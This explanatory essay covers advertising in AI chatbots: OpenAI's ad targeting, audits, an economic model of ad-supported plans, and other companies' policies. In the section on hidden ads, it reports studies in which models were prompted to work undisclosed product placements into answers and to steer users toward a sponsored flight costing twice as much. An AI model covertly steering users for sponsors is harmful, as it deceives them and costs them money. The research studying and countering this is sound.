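OpenAI says that the data it uses for ads now depends on the user's country and settings. The American test in February used past chats as well as the current topic. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described stricter terms, under which the system starts with only the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device, and OpenAI asks for permission before it uses anything more. Privacy law may explain the stricter terms better than competition does, since OpenAI brought ads to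 31 European countries that month.

#### Outside checks

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, is the first independent audit of these ads. It used 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing lower-income people were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *CHO-Bench* (2026), which reuses the audit's data, reports 3,602 ads in 127,801 conversations, or about one for every 35. Search Engine Land reports a much higher rate on the free plan, about one for every five questions. The rates probably differ because they come from different questions and accounts, so ordinary users can't tell from either one how many ads to expect.

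Search Engine Land also reports that a question naming DoorDash or Netflix sometimes brought up an ad for a direct competitor. Such ads could help users by showing them an alternative.

OpenAI has since tried ad formats closer to its main service. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent paid for by the advertiser, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In October it announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, and it says it will label them and keep them separate from the user's image, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic had predicted that advertising would expand once a company depended on it. But OpenAI had already said in January that users might soon be able to question an ad directly, so the sponsored agents were not a change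 of plan.

### Ads hidden inside answers

Anthropic's commercials made fun of chatbots that work ads into their answers. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, but researchers have built a chatbot that does. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use one of three versions for about half an hour, telling them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One version was an ordinary chatbot. Another guessed the user's interests from the chat and worked a matching product into its answers. The third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link. The researchers used only instructions to get this behavior from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, without retraining either model.

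In the versions with ads, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised they were ads. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only three or four people clicked on it.

The GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads got the highest average ratings for helpfulness, credibility and relevance, above the same model without ads. But when Tang and colleagues had a language model grade answers to a standard set of questions, it scored the version with ads lower in every category. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, two of the researchers put the loss of quality on many tasks at 3 to 4 percent. Each version of each model had only about thirty users, so the preference for hidden ads may not hold up in a larger study. Labels reduced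 people's trust, so a company that hid its ads could get better ratings than one that disclosed them.

Hidden advertising can also cost users money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective, a request of about thirty tokens, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open models and eliminated them on two from OpenAI.

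A defence this easy can help hidden advertising survive. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $200 more and asking for a table takes 10 cents' worth of trouble. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, companies could then keep hiding the sponsorship if more than one user in 2,000 were naive. A rival that exposed the practice would mainly teach people to ask for a table, which they could do without switching assistants. The defence might stop working, though, if a company trained its model to favour sponsors instead of just instructing it to.

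### Who gains from plans with ads

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. Better quality requires more computing but makes ads more valuable, because the system understands the user better. Ads make the service less useful, for example because people trust it less or tell it less about themselves. The company is a monopolist, so the model can show who benefits from ads but not how competition affects the outcome.

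A user's type θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value quality. Serving people with a low θ has a hidden cost to the company, because a good cheap plan tempts others away from the expensive one. The company therefore looks at an adjusted value:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users with a type below θ, and f(θ) shows how common that type is. If users are spread evenly, v(θ) is 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half, so without ads the company gives them no useful service. Suppose ads halve the usefulness of the service but earn 0.2 for each unit of quality. Serving a user is then profitable when 0.5(2θ − 1) + 0.2 is positive, or when θ is above 0.3. Ads would bring useful service to users between 0.3 and 0.5, another fifth of the population.

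Ads can also leave other users worse off, including those who never see one. Suppose a subscriber values the premium plan at $25 and the middle plan at $12, and the middle plan costs $8. The subscriber would gain $4 from the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $21 for premium. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $10, the company can raise the premium price to $23 without improving the premium plan.

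Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on ads can be better for users overall than no limit or a ban. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, but a ban removes the ad revenue that pays for them. They also find that cheaper computing can lead the company to show fewer ads and still earn more from them, because each ad is worth more.

The model only partly fits OpenAI's choices. The company introduced the $8 Go plan in the United States the same day it announced ads, which supports its claim that ads widen access. But investors and subscribers had already been funding a free ChatGPT plan for years. The Plus plan still costs $20, so ads haven't yet led to the higher premium price that the model predicts. Competition may be holding that price down.

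### Other companies' policies

Anthropic's line that ads were "coming to AI" was slightly out of date, because Microsoft had shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. The sources for the table are Forrester, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, and a January 2026 Fortune report.

| Company | Advertising in its AI products |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot since September 2023, when it was called Bing Chat |
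| Google | Ads in the AI answers on its search pages, but none in the Gemini app as of January 2026 |
| Perplexity | Ads from November 2024, apparently on hold by February 2026 |
| Meta | Uses chats with its AI to choose ads on its other services |
| OpenAI | Ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | No ads in Claude as of May 2026 |

Competition hasn't pushed all these companies towards the same policy. Google can keep ads out of Gemini more easily than OpenAI can keep them out of ChatGPT, because Google's search business already earns much from advertising. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up little by promising not to show ads.

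Forrester doubts that Anthropic's promise will last. It points out that Altman changed his mind about ads, and that a company can attract users with an ad-free service and add ads later. Anthropic allowed for a change by saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to "revisit this approach". But the campaign has made a reversal more embarrassing, and OpenAI would have good reason to publicise it. Users would also notice labelled ads in Claude immediately.
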